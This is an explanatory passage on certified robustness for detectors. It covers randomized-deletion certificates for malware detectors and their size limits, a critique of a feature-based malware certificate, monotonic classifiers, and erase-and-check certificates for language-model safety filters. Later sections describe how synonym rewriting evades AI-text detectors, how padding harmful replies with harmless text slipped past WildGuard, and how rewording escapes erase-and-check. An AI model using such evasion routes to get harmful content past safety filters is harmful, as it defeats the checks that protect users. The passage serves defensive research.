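If μ = 0.99, ν = 0.5 and p = 0.995, then r = log(0.51)/log(0.995) = 134.3, so an attacker cannot change the verdict by changing up to 134 bytes. Huang and colleagues proved that the same radius covers any mixture of replaced, inserted and deleted bytes. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector and has unlimited computing power.

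In practice nobody can calculate μ exactly, because a file has too many possible remainders. Huang and colleagues instead estimate a value that μ very probably exceeds, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability. A certificate also guarantees only that small changes to a file won't change the verdict, so if the detector wrongly passes a malicious file, the certificate covers that mistake for slightly altered versions too.

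On one collection of Windows programs, the detector had a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes, meaning that it classified 91% of the test files correctly and could guarantee those verdicts against any 128 edits. This guarantee has some practical value because an attacker could evade most rules in a widely used set of hand-written malware rules with changes of that size. Huang and colleagues found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule.

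### Why ordinary rewriting falls outside the radius

The radius can't exceed log(0.5)/log p at a threshold of 0.5, even when every remainder gets the same verdict (μ = 1). Raising this limit requires deleting more of the file, which leaves less for the detector to classify. The table compares the limit with the median radius that Huang and colleagues measured.

| Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy on unaltered files | Largest possible radius | Median radius | Median radius as a share of the file |
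|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | no certificate | no certificate | no certificate |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 bytes | 0.002% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes | 0.026% |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 138 bytes | 137 bytes | 0.056% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 692 bytes | 688 bytes | 0.227% |

The median radius is already close to the limit in every row, so a more confident classifier would hardly increase it. Accuracy fell more on a second collection of programs, from 98.9% to 86.9% when the method deleted 99% of the bytes.

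A developer can get a larger radius for malicious files by lowering the threshold for calling a file malicious. Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes without losing accuracy. According to the formula, a radius that large requires flagging a file when only about 5% of its remainders look malicious. The guarantee for harmless files becomes weaker, but few attackers want to make a harmless file look malicious.

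Rewriting a program can take more edits than this. Moving a block of 500 bytes elsewhere in a file can count as 500 deletions and 500 insertions, about seven times the median radius of 137. Borrowed code added as padding can be much longer. Huang and colleagues tried six published attacks, and four usually made far more changes than the certificate covered. Four of the six attacks still succeeded less often against their detector than against ordinary MalConv, but outside the radius this is only a test result, as with adversarial training.

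The method can also count edits in whole machine instructions instead of bytes. Replacing a long instruction then counts as one edit, which suits some kinds of rewriting better, but moving a large block of code still counts as many.

For text, the problem is worse. If someone replaces a fifth of the words in a 300-word essay, as in the synonym experiments on AI-text detectors, RS-Del would have to delete at least 98.85% of the essay to cover the 60 changed words at a threshold of 0.5. That leaves between three and four words on average, too few for any detector to judge the essay reliably. A longer essay doesn't help, because the number of replaced words grows with its length and the average left after deletion is still between three and four.

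Counting edits is also a poor way to measure changes in meaning. Huang and colleagues point out that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat". A certificate that covered one changed word would require the same verdict on all three, which is wrong if the detector is supposed to recognise hostility. A radius too small to cover a harmless paraphrase can therefore still be large enough to include a one-word change that reverses the meaning. Some earlier research avoids such reversals by certifying only replacements from a fixed list of synonyms.

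### A certificate based on features

Some rewrites change many bytes but few of the features a detector uses, so a certificate for features might cover more rewrites than one for bytes. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a feature certificate for a classifier that uses 2,381 features of a Windows program. The method makes 50 copies of the feature list, and in each copy it sets some groups of features to zero and adds random noise to about a tenth of those that remain. The classifier labels every copy, and the majority label becomes the result. In an example with 100 copies, the classifier labels 90 as malicious, and the calculated radius is 0.23.

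That radius is a distance between lists of features, not a number of edits to a program. If a feature is a plain count, such as the number of sections in a file, changing it by one exceeds the radius of 0.23. The certificate would be useful against rewriting only if someone showed that a certain kind of rewrite always moves the features less than the radius, which Giri and colleagues don't prove.

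The guarantee is also doubtful. The formula for the radius comes from a method that adds noise to every feature, but the paper's method leaves most features without noise. Suppose the classifier's output depends on one feature that lies just above a cutoff. In most copies this feature has no noise, so a tiny change, well within the stated radius, could push it below the cutoff and reverse most of the votes.

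The tests don't show whether the method helps against rewriting, because rewriting alone barely reduced detection. After an automatic tool had rewritten the malware, the ordinary classifier still caught 99.80% of it and the new one caught 99.86%. A large difference appeared only when the researchers also disturbed the features artificially. With a tenth of the feature groups disturbed, the ordinary classifier caught 94.77%, while the new one still caught 99.86%. The paper concludes that rewriting significantly degrades ordinary classifiers, but its figures for rewriting alone don't support this.

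### Guarantees against added material

A guarantee can cover changes of any size if it is limited to one kind of change. Huang and colleagues cite earlier malware classifiers that are provably robust because they are monotonic, which means adding a feature can never lower the score. DREBIN lacks this property, so an attacker can get a malicious app past it by adding harmless-looking components. If DREBIN had no negative weights, adding components could never lower an app's score.

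The proof is simple, but it doesn't cover an attacker who hides or removes suspicious features. A monotonic classifier also can't treat harmless features as evidence that an app is safe, so it may raise more false alarms.

Erase-and-check, a method proposed by Aounon Kumar and colleagues in 2023, uses a similar idea to give a certificate for language-model safety filters. The filter checks a message and many versions of it with some words removed, and blocks the message if it classifies any of them as harmful. If an attacker adds up to 20 words to the end of a message that the filter classifies as harmful, the filter will still block the longer message as long as it checks the versions with the last 1 to 20 words removed, because one of them is the original message.

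Checking shorter versions of a message addresses WildGuard's failure to catch harmful replies surrounded by harmless text. If the method removed enough text from both ends, it would catch every harmful reply that WildGuard catches without the surrounding text. But the number of versions grows quickly if the added words can be anywhere in the message, and every extra version is another chance of a false alarm. The guarantee no longer holds when someone rewords the harmful part, because the original wording is then not among the versions checked.
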